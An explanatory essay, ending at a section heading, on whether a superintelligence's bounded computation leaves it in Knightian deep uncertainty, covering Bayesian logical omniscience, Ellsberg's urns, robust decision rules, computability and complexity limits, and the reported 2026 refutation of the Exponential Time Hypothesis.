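# Logical uncertainty and deep uncertainty: would a superintelligence's computational limits call for robust choice?

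## What logical uncertainty and deep uncertainty are

A reasoner can have a complete and correct model of a situation and still not know what will happen, because working out what the model implies takes more computation than the reasoner has. Philosophers and computer scientists call this logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. Economists and policy analysts study deep uncertainty, in which nobody can justify any single model or probability distribution. They have developed decision rules for it that aim for acceptable results across many possibilities, whereas the textbook rule aims for the best result on average. The question connecting the two subjects is whether a reasoner that lacks only computing power can be deeply uncertain in the economists' sense, and whether it should then follow their decision rules.

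A superintelligence, meaning a reasoner far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, is the hardest test of that question. It would presumably have better models than any human institution and more computing power to run them. But it would still be a physical system with finite time, memory and energy for computation, so it would be a bounded reasoner, like people and today's computers.

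### Knowing the model without knowing its consequences

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes the extreme case of logical uncertainty. An agent knows the true laws of physics and the exact initial state of the universe, but it is far smaller than the universe and cannot simulate it, so it can infer the consequences of its knowledge only very roughly. Learning theorists call a problem realizable when the true environment is among the hypotheses the learner considers, and they usually regard this as the favorable case. This agent has ruled out every hypothesis except the true one, yet it may still be unable to predict whether it will rain tomorrow.

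LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty*, a reference page on an online forum about reasoning, gives the smaller example of whether the googolth digit of pi is odd. (A googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros.) The definition of pi fixes the answer, so anyone who knows the definition needs no more information, only the calculation. But if someone has just flipped a coin in the next room, no amount of thinking will reveal how it landed. This is empirical uncertainty, which only new observations could remove.

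Most practical questions involve both empirical and logical uncertainty. A weather forecaster does not know the exact temperature of the ocean, or exactly what the equations of the atmosphere yield for any given temperature. The logical part is the uncertainty that unlimited computation would remove. It counts as logical even if people resolve it by observation. Someone who reads the product of two numbers off a calculator has made an observation, but the uncertainty it removed was logical because arithmetic alone could have given the same answer.

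### Where Bayesian theory assumes logical omniscience

The standard theory of rational uncertainty does not allow for the forecaster's second problem. In this theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains, belief comes in degrees, called credences, which can be written as numbers from 0 to 1. Credences are governed by two norms, probabilism and conditionalization. Probabilism requires a person's credences to obey the laws of probability. Conditionalization requires a person who receives evidence to lower their credence in every possibility it excludes to 0, then scale up the rest until they again sum to 1.

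Probabilism requires credence 1 in every logical truth, credence 0 in every logical falsehood, and never more credence in a claim than in anything that follows from it (Pettigrew 2020, *Logical ignorance and logical learning*). Only someone who is logically omniscient, meaning that they know every logical consequence of what they believe, could be sure of meeting these requirements.

Bayesians support the demand with a betting argument. Suppose someone gives credence 0.1 to a statement that is in fact a contradiction, but one that is long and hard to spot. If belief and betting are linked in the usual way, this person should be willing to pay $9 for a ticket that pays $100 if the statement is true. The statement is false in every logically possible world, so the person is certain to lose the $9. Philosophers call a bet or set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and they treat being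 open to one as a sign of irrational belief. A parallel argument uses accuracy instead of money. For any set of credences that breaks the laws of probability, there is another set that is closer to the truth in every logically possible world.

Pettigrew nonetheless finds the conclusion at odds with ordinary judgement. For example, a first-year logic student who has just learned to draw truth tables might come across the formula (((p → q) → p) → p), a logical truth known as Peirce's Law. The student starts out unsure, fills in the four rows one at a time, and grows more confident with each. It would be odd to call the student irrational at any point.

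The assumption also sits inside the everyday business of testing a hypothesis. Bayes' theorem gives the credence a person should have in a hypothesis h after seeing evidence e:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

P(e | h) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, so setting it requires knowing what the hypothesis implies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of the 1919 eclipse, when astronomers saw light bend near the Sun, as Einstein's general theory of relativity entails. To illustrate with invented numbers, a physicist gives the theory credence 0.2 before the eclipse and gives the bending a probability of 0.25 if the theory is false. This physicist has derived the bending from the theory and so sets P(e | h) to 1, and the observation raises the theory's credence from 0.2 to 0.5. A colleague has the same equations and the same starting credences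 but has never derived the bending and, for want of a better estimate, gives it 0.25 under the theory too. The same observation leaves the colleague's credence in the theory at 0.2.

Demski and Garrabrant conclude that someone who does not know a belief's consequences does not know how much credit to give it for a successful prediction. So logical uncertainty arises in ordinary learning from experience as well as in mathematics.

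Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires even ideal agents to be logically omniscient. Pettigrew thinks it does, for agents with no limits on computation, processing or storage. Dogramaci, in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, argues that no reading of "ideally rational" makes the requirement defensible. A superintelligence built out of matter is not ideal in Pettigrew's sense, so it need not be logically omniscient on either view.

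### Deep uncertainty

Economists trace their version of the idea to *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (Knight, 1921). Knight used "risk" only for uncertainty that we can measure, and "uncertainty" for the kind we cannot. Measurement needs a group of similar cases. A champagne maker cannot say which bottles will burst but knows what share will, and can treat the breakage as a fixed cost, like wages. When a situation is too unusual to group with others, nobody can know such a share, and Knight thought most business judgements are of this sort.

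Knight wrote that the distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty makes no difference to conduct in a single case, because the person expresses a hunch as a fraction and treats it like any other probability. One of his examples is an urn that holds red and black balls in unknown numbers. He thought someone who had to bet on a draw would have to act as if red and black were equally likely.

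Forty years later Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, considered nearly the same urn and found that many people do not act that way. One urn holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. A second holds exactly 50 of each. A bettor wins $100 by naming the colour of the ball drawn. Most of the people he asked preferred the second urn whether they were betting on red or on black. No credences fit both preferences, because they imply a credence below 0.5 that the first urn will give red and a credence below 0.5 that it will give black, and the two must sum to 1.

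Ellsberg's subjects included leading decision theorists at the seminars where he presented the work. Leonard Savage was among those who stood by the pattern after reflection, even though it violates his own axioms. Others, including the economist Paul Samuelson, kept to the axioms. A minority favoured the unknown urn both times, which violates the axioms just as badly, and Ellsberg thought them no less reasonable. The experiment is therefore good evidence that thoughtful people do not always act on a single probability, but it does not settle whether they should.

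A credal set is one way to represent the beliefs of someone facing the unknown urn. It is a set of probability distributions, used when no single distribution captures what the person believes. For this urn, the set might contain a distribution for every probability of drawing red, from 0 to 1.

Policy analysts later widened the idea. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND Corporation study of long-term planning, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) define deep uncertainty as when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of the system, the probabilities to put into it, or the value of the possible outcomes. Climate economists have adopted the term, and *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) treats "Knightian uncertainty" and "ambiguity" as names for the same thing in parallel literatures. These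 concepts only loosely match, since Knight was concerned with a lack of comparable cases and Ellsberg with low confidence in thin information, while the RAND definition also covers disagreements about values. A single reasoner with settled goals has no such disagreements, so its deep uncertainty consists of having no single model or probability distribution that it could justify.

Being unable to run its model does not by definition make a reasoner deeply uncertain. The policy analysts assume they can run their models. Lempert and colleagues write that computers can project the implications of assumptions "no matter how long or complex the causal chains." Their difficulty is that they have many rival models, each taking little enough compute to run thousands of times, and no way to choose among them. The agent that knows the physics of its universe has the opposite problem, since it has one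 model that it knows to be right but not enough compute to run it.

### Three decision rules and two defences

The expected value of an action is the sum of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. A reasoner with a single credence for everything that matters can calculate this for each action and choose the one with the highest expected value. A reasoner with a credal set (a set of probability distributions) can get a different expected value from each distribution, so it needs a further rule for choosing.

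Robust rules aim for acceptable results across many models or distributions. One such rule, maximin expected value, picks the action whose lowest expected value across the credal set is highest. This explains why most people in Ellsberg's experiment preferred the 50–50 urn. A bet on that urn has an expected value of $50 under every distribution, while a bet on either colour from the unknown urn has an expected value of $0 under the least favourable distribution. The older maximin rule, which considers only worst payoffs, cannot explain the preference because every bet's worst payoff is $0.

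The minimax regret rule is to choose the action whose largest regret is smallest, where an action's regret in a given state of the world is the difference between its payoff and the payoff of the best action for that state. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) describes how the economists Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio applied the rule to climate policy, using six prominent climate models with no basis for choosing among them. Climate economists also use maximin, though the survey *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) says its recommendations are often too conservative.

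An invented example shows how the rules can recommend different choices over a purely logical question. A reasoner has to protect a computer network from a hostile program whose complete code it has. Let S be the claim that the program will attack through the mail server. The code determines whether S is true, but tracing what the code does would take more effort than the answer is worth. The reasoner can build a specialised defence, which has a value of 100 if S is true and 0 if it is false, or a general defence, which has a value of 55 either way.

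| | Specialised defence | General defence |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff if S is true | 100 | 55 |
| Payoff if S is false | 0 | 55 |
| Expected value at credence 0.6 | 60 | 55 |
| Lowest expected value, credences 0.2 to 0.8 | 20 | 55 |
| Largest regret | 55 | 45 |

A reasoner that maximises expected value and has a credence of 0.6 in S builds the specialised defence, because its expected value is 60 and the general defence's is 55. If the reasoner can justify nothing narrower than a credal set from 0.2 to 0.8, the specialised defence's expected value could be as low as 20, so maximin selects the general defence. Minimax regret also selects it, because it falls at most 45 short of the best choice (when S is true), while the specialised defence can fall 55 short (when S is false).

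For the reasoner with credence 0.6, the answer is worth 22. If it knew whether S was true, it would collect 100 when S is true and 55 when S is false, for an expected payoff of 82. Without the answer it expects 60. Tracing the code would therefore leave it worse off on average if doing so reduced its payoff by more than 22.

Whether the rules disagree depends on the numbers. Expected value favours the specialised defence at credences above 0.55, and maximin would too if the whole credal set lay above that point. A reasoner that replaced its range with the midpoint, 0.5, would choose the general defence by expected value. Ellsberg proposed one of the rules in between, which mixes an action's value under the best available estimate with its lowest value and gives the estimate more weight the more one trusts it. With an estimate of 0.6, this rule would favour the specialised defence only if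 the estimate's weight were above 0.875.

### The three links in the argument

For a superintelligence's computational limits to call for robust choice, three claims have to hold:

1. No physical reasoner is logically omniscient.
2. Some of the uncertainty this leaves has no single probability that the reasoner could justify.
3. Where that is so, a reasoner does better with a robust rule than by settling on a probability anyway and maximising expected value.

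One can accept the first claim, which rests largely on proofs about the limits of computation, without accepting the second. For example, nobody knows the googolth digit of pi, but 0.5 seems like a good credence that it is odd. One can also accept the second claim without the third, as Knight in effect did for the isolated case. In the network example, the range from 0.2 to 0.8 is only an assumption. The argument needs a reason why a reasoner with the attacker's whole code would be left with a range, when it could think for as long as its resources allow and then choose a single probability.

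## Why no physical reasoner can know everything its beliefs imply

Several independent proofs, based on different assumptions, show that no physical reasoner is logically omniscient. The strongest apply even to a reasoner with unlimited time, provided a computer program could reproduce its thinking. Others assume a time limit, or an estimate of how much computing the matter in the universe could support. Computer scientists also rely on unproved conjectures about how hard particular problems are, and in October 2026 AI systems refuted one of the most widely used conjectures.

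### Questions that no program can always answer

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt or run forever. Suppose a program H could do this. Someone could use H to write another program, D, which takes the code of any program p and runs H to find out whether p would halt when given its own code as input. D then runs forever if the answer is yes and halts if the answer is no. So when D is given its own code, it runs forever if H's answer is that D will halt, and halts if H's answer is that D will run forever. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

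This limit also applies to a reasoner that has credences instead of giving yes-or-no answers. A logically omniscient reasoner that accepts the usual axioms of arithmetic has credence 1 in every theorem (a sentence that follows from the axioms) and credence 0 in every refutable sentence (one whose negation follows from them). It can have credences in between for sentences that the axioms leave undecided.

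Suppose a program C computes such credences to two decimal places. It accepts any sentence of arithmetic and always finishes. Someone could then write a program G that works like this:

1. G writes out the sentence "G prints 0". (By a standard technique a program can contain a description of its own code, and sentences of arithmetic can describe programs by coding them as numbers.)
2. G runs C to get a credence in that sentence.
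3. If the credence is above 0.5, G prints 1. Otherwise G prints 0.

Whenever a program finishes, the axioms of arithmetic can prove what it printed by following it step by step. If C's credence is above 0.5, G prints 1, so the sentence is refutable and its credence should have been 0. If C's credence is 0.5 or lower, G prints 0, so the sentence is a theorem and its credence should have been 1. C gets the sentence wrong in both cases. Logicians call the theorems and the refutable sentences inseparable, because no program can sort all sentences into two groups with every theorem in one and every refutable sentence in the other.

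This argument assumes that the axioms are consistent and that a program could compute the reasoner's credences. It doesn't use the laws of probability, so no computable assignment of credences succeeds, even an incoherent one. No known physical process computes something that no program can, but this is an observation about known physics, not a theorem.

In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Lopez-Wild proposes that a theory of rational belief should require only what is computable. Jennifer Carr had objected that theories of bounded rationality have no principled way to decide which of a reasoner's limitations should excuse it from a norm. Lopez-Wild replies that computability is the same limit for a person, a computer and a dog, and that a norm no computable agent can satisfy does not apply to real agents. By that standard, nobody has to be certain of every theorem. Agents can still use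 probability, because most of the probability distributions that statisticians use in practice are computable.

A computable reasoner can also reach the right answer about any given theorem by going through all possible proofs in order and raising its credence in the theorem to 1 when it finds a proof. But it will never have proved every theorem, and it has no general way to tell a theorem it has not yet proved from a sentence that has no proof.

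### Questions that take longer than the time available

Anyone can run G to answer the question that defeats C, and G finishes shortly after C does. C fails because it has to give its credence before G prints anything. So a reasoner with a deadline will miss some answers that it could have found with a slightly later one.

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved a general version of this in 1965, now called the time hierarchy theorem. For any reasonable time budget, there are yes-or-no problems that no program can always solve within the budget, but that some program can always solve with somewhat more time. For example, some problem can be solved in about n³ steps on inputs of length n, but not in about n² steps. The proof, which relies on no unproved assumptions, builds a program that takes the code of any program p, runs p on that code until the budget runs out, and gives the opposite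 of p's answer. Every program that finishes within the budget therefore disagrees with the new program on at least one input. The new program needs extra time because it has to count steps while it runs p.

The same construction works against a particular machine. Suppose a superintelligence can run for at most T steps on any one question. Someone writes a program that runs a copy of the superintelligence for T steps on the question of whether this very program will print 1. The program then prints 0 if the copy answers yes, and 1 otherwise. However large T is, the superintelligence cannot predict the program's output within T steps, even if it can read all the code. A less capable reasoner with a little more time could find the output by running the program.

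These problems are artificial, constructed only to contradict someone, but the theorem also applies to some natural ones. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed in 1981 that perfect play in a version of chess on n by n boards takes time exponential in n. Their proof uses the hierarchy theorem and does not rely on any unproven conjecture. The result describes how difficulty grows with board size, so it does not settle how hard chess is on the ordinary 64-square board.

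### Sequences that a predictor never learns

A reasoner that learns from experience has the same weakness. A predictor is a program that reads the bits of a sequence so far and computes a credence that the next bit will be 1. For any predictor, we can define a sequence whose next bit is 0 when that credence is at least 0.5, and 1 otherwise. The predictor never assigns the correct next bit a credence above 0.5, even though the sequence can be computed by running the predictor and comparing its credence with 0.5. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a construction of this kind in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's project of finding a formal rule for learning from experience.

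For example, after n bits, k of which were ones, Laplace's rule of succession gives credence (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next bit will be 1.

| Round | Ones so far | Credence that the next bit is 1 | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 of 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 of 3 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 of 4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 of 5 | 3/7 | 1 |

The sequence that defeats the rule is 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever, an easy pattern to continue. The statistician Philip Dawid pointed out in 1985 that forecasts on such a sequence are also badly calibrated, meaning that they don't match how often things happen. In the table, the next digit is always 0 after a credence of 1/2 and always 1 after a lower credence.

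A better predictor would predict the alternation, but it is also a program, so there is another sequence, probably a much more complicated one, that it fails to predict. This holds even for a Bayesian learner that starts with a huge set of hypotheses. Its forecasts converge on the truth if it gives the true sequence positive credence, so the sequence it fails to predict must be missing from that set. For every computable learner, therefore, some computable environment makes the learning problem non-realizable.

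For this to happen outside a proof, something in the environment has to compute the reasoner's predictions and act against them. The weather does not do that, but a rival might. In the network example, a hostile program with a copy of the defender's prediction procedure could run it and then attack where the defender did not expect it. The program would need at least as much computing time as the defender spent on the prediction. A superintelligence would therefore be exposed mainly to opponents about as powerful as itself.

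### How many steps physics allows

These theorems hold however large the time budget is, but physicists have estimated how large it could be. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the Sun's entire output for a year could power about 4 × 10⁵⁴ erasures. This limit assumes that the computer erases its intermediate results. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run backwards, could in principle avoid most of this energy use.

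In the 1960s, Hans Bremermann proposed a limit on how fast a computer can run. He combined the energy contained in matter with the quantum relation between energy and frequency, and got a maximum of c²/h, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second for each kilogram of computer (c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant). In 2002, Seth Lloyd estimated that the observable universe could have performed about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang. As a rough check, multiplying Bremermann's rate by the universe's mass of ordinary matter (about 10⁵³ kilograms) and its age (about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds) gives about 6 × 10¹²⁰.

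Even a fairly small problem can exceed such a budget. The satisfiability problem is to find out whether any assignment of true or false to the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that exhaustive search, which tries all 2ⁿ assignments of n variables, always finds the answer. For 400 variables, that is 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰, assignments. Checking each one takes many operations, so the search would need more operations than the universe could have performed. This conclusion does not depend much on the accuracy of Lloyd's estimate. If the estimate were a thousand times too low, ten more variables would make up the difference. Quantum computers would make a larger difference, because quantum search needs only about the square root of the number of assignments and so would reach the same limit at about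 800 variables.

Some algorithms are faster than exhaustive search. Cook describes one that Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer published in 1985 for 3-SAT, the version of the problem in which the formula is a list of clauses with at most three variables each. Its running time for n variables grows as φⁿ, where φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618. For 400 variables φⁿ is about 4 × 10⁸³, and it reaches 10¹²⁰ at about 575 variables. Physics limits how many steps a reasoner can take, but whether a question exceeds that limit depends on the best possible method of answering it. For most practical questions, nobody has proved what the best method is.

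### P versus NP

Computer scientists usually ask how fast the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. A problem is in the class P if some algorithm always solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. It is in the class NP if an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, in which someone at Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows how to find one significantly faster than by trying every group.

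This problem is equivalent to satisfiability and tens of thousands of other problems in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP. Whether such an algorithm exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026.

Whether P = NP matters for logical uncertainty because it bears on how hard it is to find proofs. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that if P = NP, one could efficiently find the proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long. If the algorithm were practical, a reasoner could settle any claim that had a reasonably short proof or disproof. It would still not be logically omniscient, because some theorems have only very long proofs and the halting argument would still apply.

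Most researchers expect that P ≠ NP. Gasarch gives two reasons in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). The first is that many people have tried and failed to find a polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability. The second, which he finds more persuasive, is that such an algorithm would solve every other problem in NP as well. He does not call either reason a proof. Fortnow also believes that P ≠ NP, but he does not expect people or AI to prove it in his lifetime, because a proof would have to show that every possible efficient algorithm fails.

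In November 2026, AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a related result for a weaker kind of computation: VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. It concerns the permanent, which is computed from a square table of numbers like the determinant but without the minus signs. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that Anthropic's proof gives a minimum size for any circuit that computes the permanent using only addition and multiplication, and that this minimum grows faster than any polynomial. The result does not depend on any unproved conjecture. However, ordinary computers can do more than add and multiply, and the proof gives no technique that covers everything they can do.

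### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its refutation

Even a proof that P ≠ NP would rule out only polynomial-time algorithms for 3-SAT. An algorithm that took 2^√n steps on a formula with n variables would be compatible with P ≠ NP, and it would settle any 400-variable formula in about a million steps. Researchers who wanted sharper estimates relied on a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. Under ETH, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c > 0. Under the strong version, SETH, no fixed improvement on exhaustive search works for every clause length. That is, for any ε > 0, there is some clause length at which no algorithm achieves a running time of 2^((1−ε)n).

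In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in conjectures such as SETH, but he thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future. Ten years later, AI systems disproved them. OpenAI announced its refutation on October 26, 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another. An internal Claude model had found its core algorithm ten days earlier with no human input. Both refutations have computer-checked proofs.

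As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, OpenAI's algorithm has a running time of about 2 raised to a constant multiple of

n × log log n / √(log n).

The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards 0 as n grows, so for any c the exponent eventually drops below cn. ETH is therefore false, and so is SETH, because SETH implies ETH.

Researchers had derived many results from the two conjectures. For example, if ETH were true, finding a group of mutual friends in a network of n people would take time exponential in n. Results like this have lost that support but may still be true. The new algorithm also does not extend to every problem in NP. Translating the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour of n cities) into 3-SAT increases the number of variables too much, so the best algorithms for the problem still take roughly 2ⁿ steps. A similar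 obstacle arises for problems whose solutions must form a connected network. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) finds that the natural way of encoding connectedness takes a number of variables proportional to n log n, and with that many the new algorithm no longer beats exponential time.

Much of the older theory still holds in a slightly weaker form. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. This hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε above 0. It would rule out the 2^√n algorithm, and even one taking 2^(n^0.99) steps, but it is consistent with what OpenAI and Anthropic found. Brunner and colleagues show that a large family of results based on ETH follow from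 it with a tiny loss in the exponent. The Satisfiability Hypothesis is also unproved, and they discuss still weaker hypotheses in case it is false.

### Why growth rates do not fix what a finite machine can do

The refutation of ETH made no difference to any formula that anyone could write down. The algorithm's running time describes what happens as the number of variables grows without limit. Even if the constant multiple in OpenAI's exponent were 1, with logarithms in base 2, the exponent for 1,000 variables would be about 1,050, slightly worse than the 1,000 for exhaustive search. The algorithm would beat exhaustive search only for formulas with more than 65,536 variables.

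The actual numbers are far larger. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate how large an input must be before its algorithm does anything other than exhaustive search. The version that achieves the stated running time is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. For a simpler version in the main text, the threshold number of variables is about 2 to the power of ten billion. The observable universe contains around 10⁸⁰ atoms, which is less than 2²⁶⁷, so no computer could store a formula large enough for either version to improve on exhaustive search.

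Anthropic's algorithm has the same problem. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculated the size at which its proved running time beats that of the best existing algorithms. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, the original version needs about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses. Majdoddin's improvements reduce this to about 2⁴²⁰, still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Majdoddin also proved that for general formulas, no algorithm built on the same grid-like plan can gain anything below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, so refining the details will not make the method practical, though a different kind of algorithm might be.

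A proof that a problem is hard can be just as uninformative about what a particular machine can do. Anthropic's lower bound on the circuit size for the permanent of an n by n table is 2 raised to a constant multiple of (log n)^(4/3). If that constant were 1, the bound would not exceed n³ until the table had more than 2²⁷ rows, or about 134 million. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow ever to use, and that existing software could handle every case people care about even if P ≠ NP.

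Some results come with explicit numbers. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports OpenAI's proof that a circuit using only the four operations of arithmetic needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions to multiply two n by n matrices. The bound has no hidden constant, so for matrices with 1,000 rows it is about 2.8 million. But no one has proved the same bound for circuits that work directly on bits, as digital computers do. Explicit limits on how well real machines can answer real questions are rare, and researchers mostly have to judge what is feasible by trying.

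### How much of the ignorance matters

Someone could accept these limits and still doubt that they affect any decision. Every belief has infinitely many consequences, and most are useless. For example, "it is raining" implies "it is raining or 7 is even", "it is raining or 9 is even", and so on. A reasoner loses nothing by never thinking of these. The proofs that some problems are hard also mostly concern worst cases. The time hierarchy theorem guarantees that each fast program fails on some input, but nobody may ever need to consider that input.

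Experience with satisfiability supports the objection. In *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow writes that algorithms have improved so much that people now rarely encounter a problem they cannot solve unless they look for one. Programmers use conflict-driven clause learning, which works backwards from each failed assignment to rule out others that would fail for the same reason. It takes exponential time in the worst case, but Fortnow is sure that the algorithm that refuted ETH will never beat it in practice.

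Cryptography is an exception, because code designers deliberately look for hard problems. Anyone who intercepts a long encrypted message in English and knows the encryption method usually has enough information to determine its contents, since only one key will turn it into readable text. The remaining uncertainty is almost entirely logical, and it may matter a great deal. Fortnow treats codebreaking separately when he asks what P = NP would let people do that they cannot already do. Nobody has proved that good codes are hard to break, and P ≠ NP would not be enough to prove it, because a code has to be hard to break for nearly every key and P ≠ NP would guarantee only that some cases are hard.

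Today's experience with solvers may not carry over to a superintelligence. People have mostly tried solvers on problems from engineering and software, which often have a structure that the solvers exploit. A superintelligence would presumably solve such problems quickly and spend its time on the remaining ones. If it had rivals, some of the remaining problems would involve predicting what the rivals will do, and the rivals would have a motive to make that hard.

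So omniscience is impossible, but the proofs do not show how much ignorance remains or whether it concerns anything important. They leave open whether the defender in the network example could find out if the hostile program will attack through the mail server. Tracing that program might take a few seconds or longer than the age of the universe. Much of a superintelligence's logical uncertainty could be about questions that it is able to answer but that are not worth the computation.

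## Bayesian probability without logical omniscience

A reasoner may leave a question unanswered because the answer is not worth the computation, yet still have to make a choice that depends on it. To compare its options by expected value, it needs a credence in each possible answer. When logic or arithmetic fixes the answer, standard Bayesian theory allows only credences of 0 and 1. Since the 1960s philosophers have looked for ways to allow credences in between. Most of their proposals keep the laws of probability and change the set of possibilities that the laws apply to.

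### Possibilities the reasoner has not ruled out

In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), Ian Hacking made the basic proposal, which is to replace logically possible worlds with personally possible ones, meaning those that the person has not yet ruled out by observation or reasoning. His reason was a flaw he saw in the betting argument for logical omniscience. According to that argument, someone with credence 0.1 in a well-hidden contradiction would pay $9 for a ticket that pays $100 if the contradiction is true, and so cannot win. Hacking replied that the loss is certain only to a person who has spotted the contradiction. The buyer has not, and can still see a way for the ticket to pay.

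Pettigrew has since built a fuller theory on this idea. It uses a theorem by Bruno de Finetti about any set of worlds, including worlds that contain contradictions. Credences avoid a sure loss across the set exactly when someone could give each world a weight, with the weights summing to 1, so that

credence in a claim = total weight of the worlds where the claim is true.

Pettigrew's norm is that a person's credences should fit some weighting of the worlds that are personally possible for them.

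How much this requires depends on what the person has worked out. Pettigrew considers three sentences, A, B and C, where C is in fact "A or B". Someone who has not noticed the connection may have any credences, even 0.9 in A and 0.1 in C. Once they notice it, their credence in C must be at least as high as each of their credences in A and B, and no higher than the sum of the two. If they then realise that A and B cannot both be true, their credence in C must equal the sum.

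Computer scientists have other ways to model agents that are not logically omniscient. The awareness method, for example, lists the claims an agent is aware of and lets it know only those. Halpern and Pucella (2007), in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, compare four such methods. All four can describe the same states of knowledge, provided that an agent may regard no world as possible. Adding probabilities rules this out, because they must sum to one across the worlds, and the methods are then no longer equivalent. For example, a model with impossible worlds can still describe an agent that is certain of two contradictory claims, but the awareness method cannot.

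### Checking a multiplication

Suppose a colleague reports that 7,387 × 4,829 = 35,671,823, and the reasoner has not done the multiplication. It has credence 0.6 that the colleague is right. If the colleague is wrong, it thinks the true product is equally likely to end in any of the ten digits, which gives each digit a credence of 0.04. (It has not yet noticed that two odd numbers have an odd product.)

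The last digit is easy to check. Since 7 × 9 = 63, the true product ends in 3, as the colleague's number does. The reasoner rules out every world in which the product ends in another digit and scales up the probabilities of the rest, so its credence in the colleague's answer rises to 0.6 / 0.64, or about 0.94.

It can then check the remainder on division by 9, which a number shares with the sum of its digits. The two factors leave remainders of 7 and 5, so their product leaves the same remainder as 35, which is 8. The colleague's number also leaves 8. If the reasoner thought a wrong answer was equally likely to leave any of the nine remainders, this match eliminates eight-ninths of the remaining probability of error.

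| Possibility | Before checking | After the last digit | After the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colleague is right | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.993 |
| The colleague is wrong and the product ends in 3 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.007 |
| The colleague is wrong and the product ends in another digit | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |

In 1968 the statistician I. J. Good wrote about "evolving" probabilities, which he later called dynamic. These change through thinking, without any new observation. In one of his examples, the position on a chessboard determines whether White can force a win, but players and programs change their estimates as they look further ahead.

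Good also proved a theorem about when information is worth having, and Hacking and Pettigrew apply it to reasoning. Suppose someone offers the reasoner a ticket for $80 that pays $100 if the colleague is right. At credence 0.6 it should decline. If it checks the last digit first, it has a 0.64 chance of finding a match, and after a match the ticket's expected profit is $13.75. Checking and then deciding is therefore worth 0.64 × $13.75 = $8.80. Doing the whole multiplication first is worth 0.6 × $20 = $12. So the quick check is worth doing if it costs less than $8.80, and the full multiplication is better only if it costs at most $3.20 more than the quick check.

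This gives Pettigrew a way to criticise people who never think. Doubting a simple tautology is irrational because removing the doubt takes almost no effort, while doubting a complicated one may be reasonable. This also explains why he thinks an ideal agent must be logically omniscient, since thinking takes such an agent no effort.

The rule does not always settle whether to think further. A person's credences in a few claims usually fit many weightings of the worlds, and further thought may be worthwhile under some of them but not others. Pettigrew says thinking is obligatory only if it is worthwhile under all of them.

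### Learning that a theory explains old evidence

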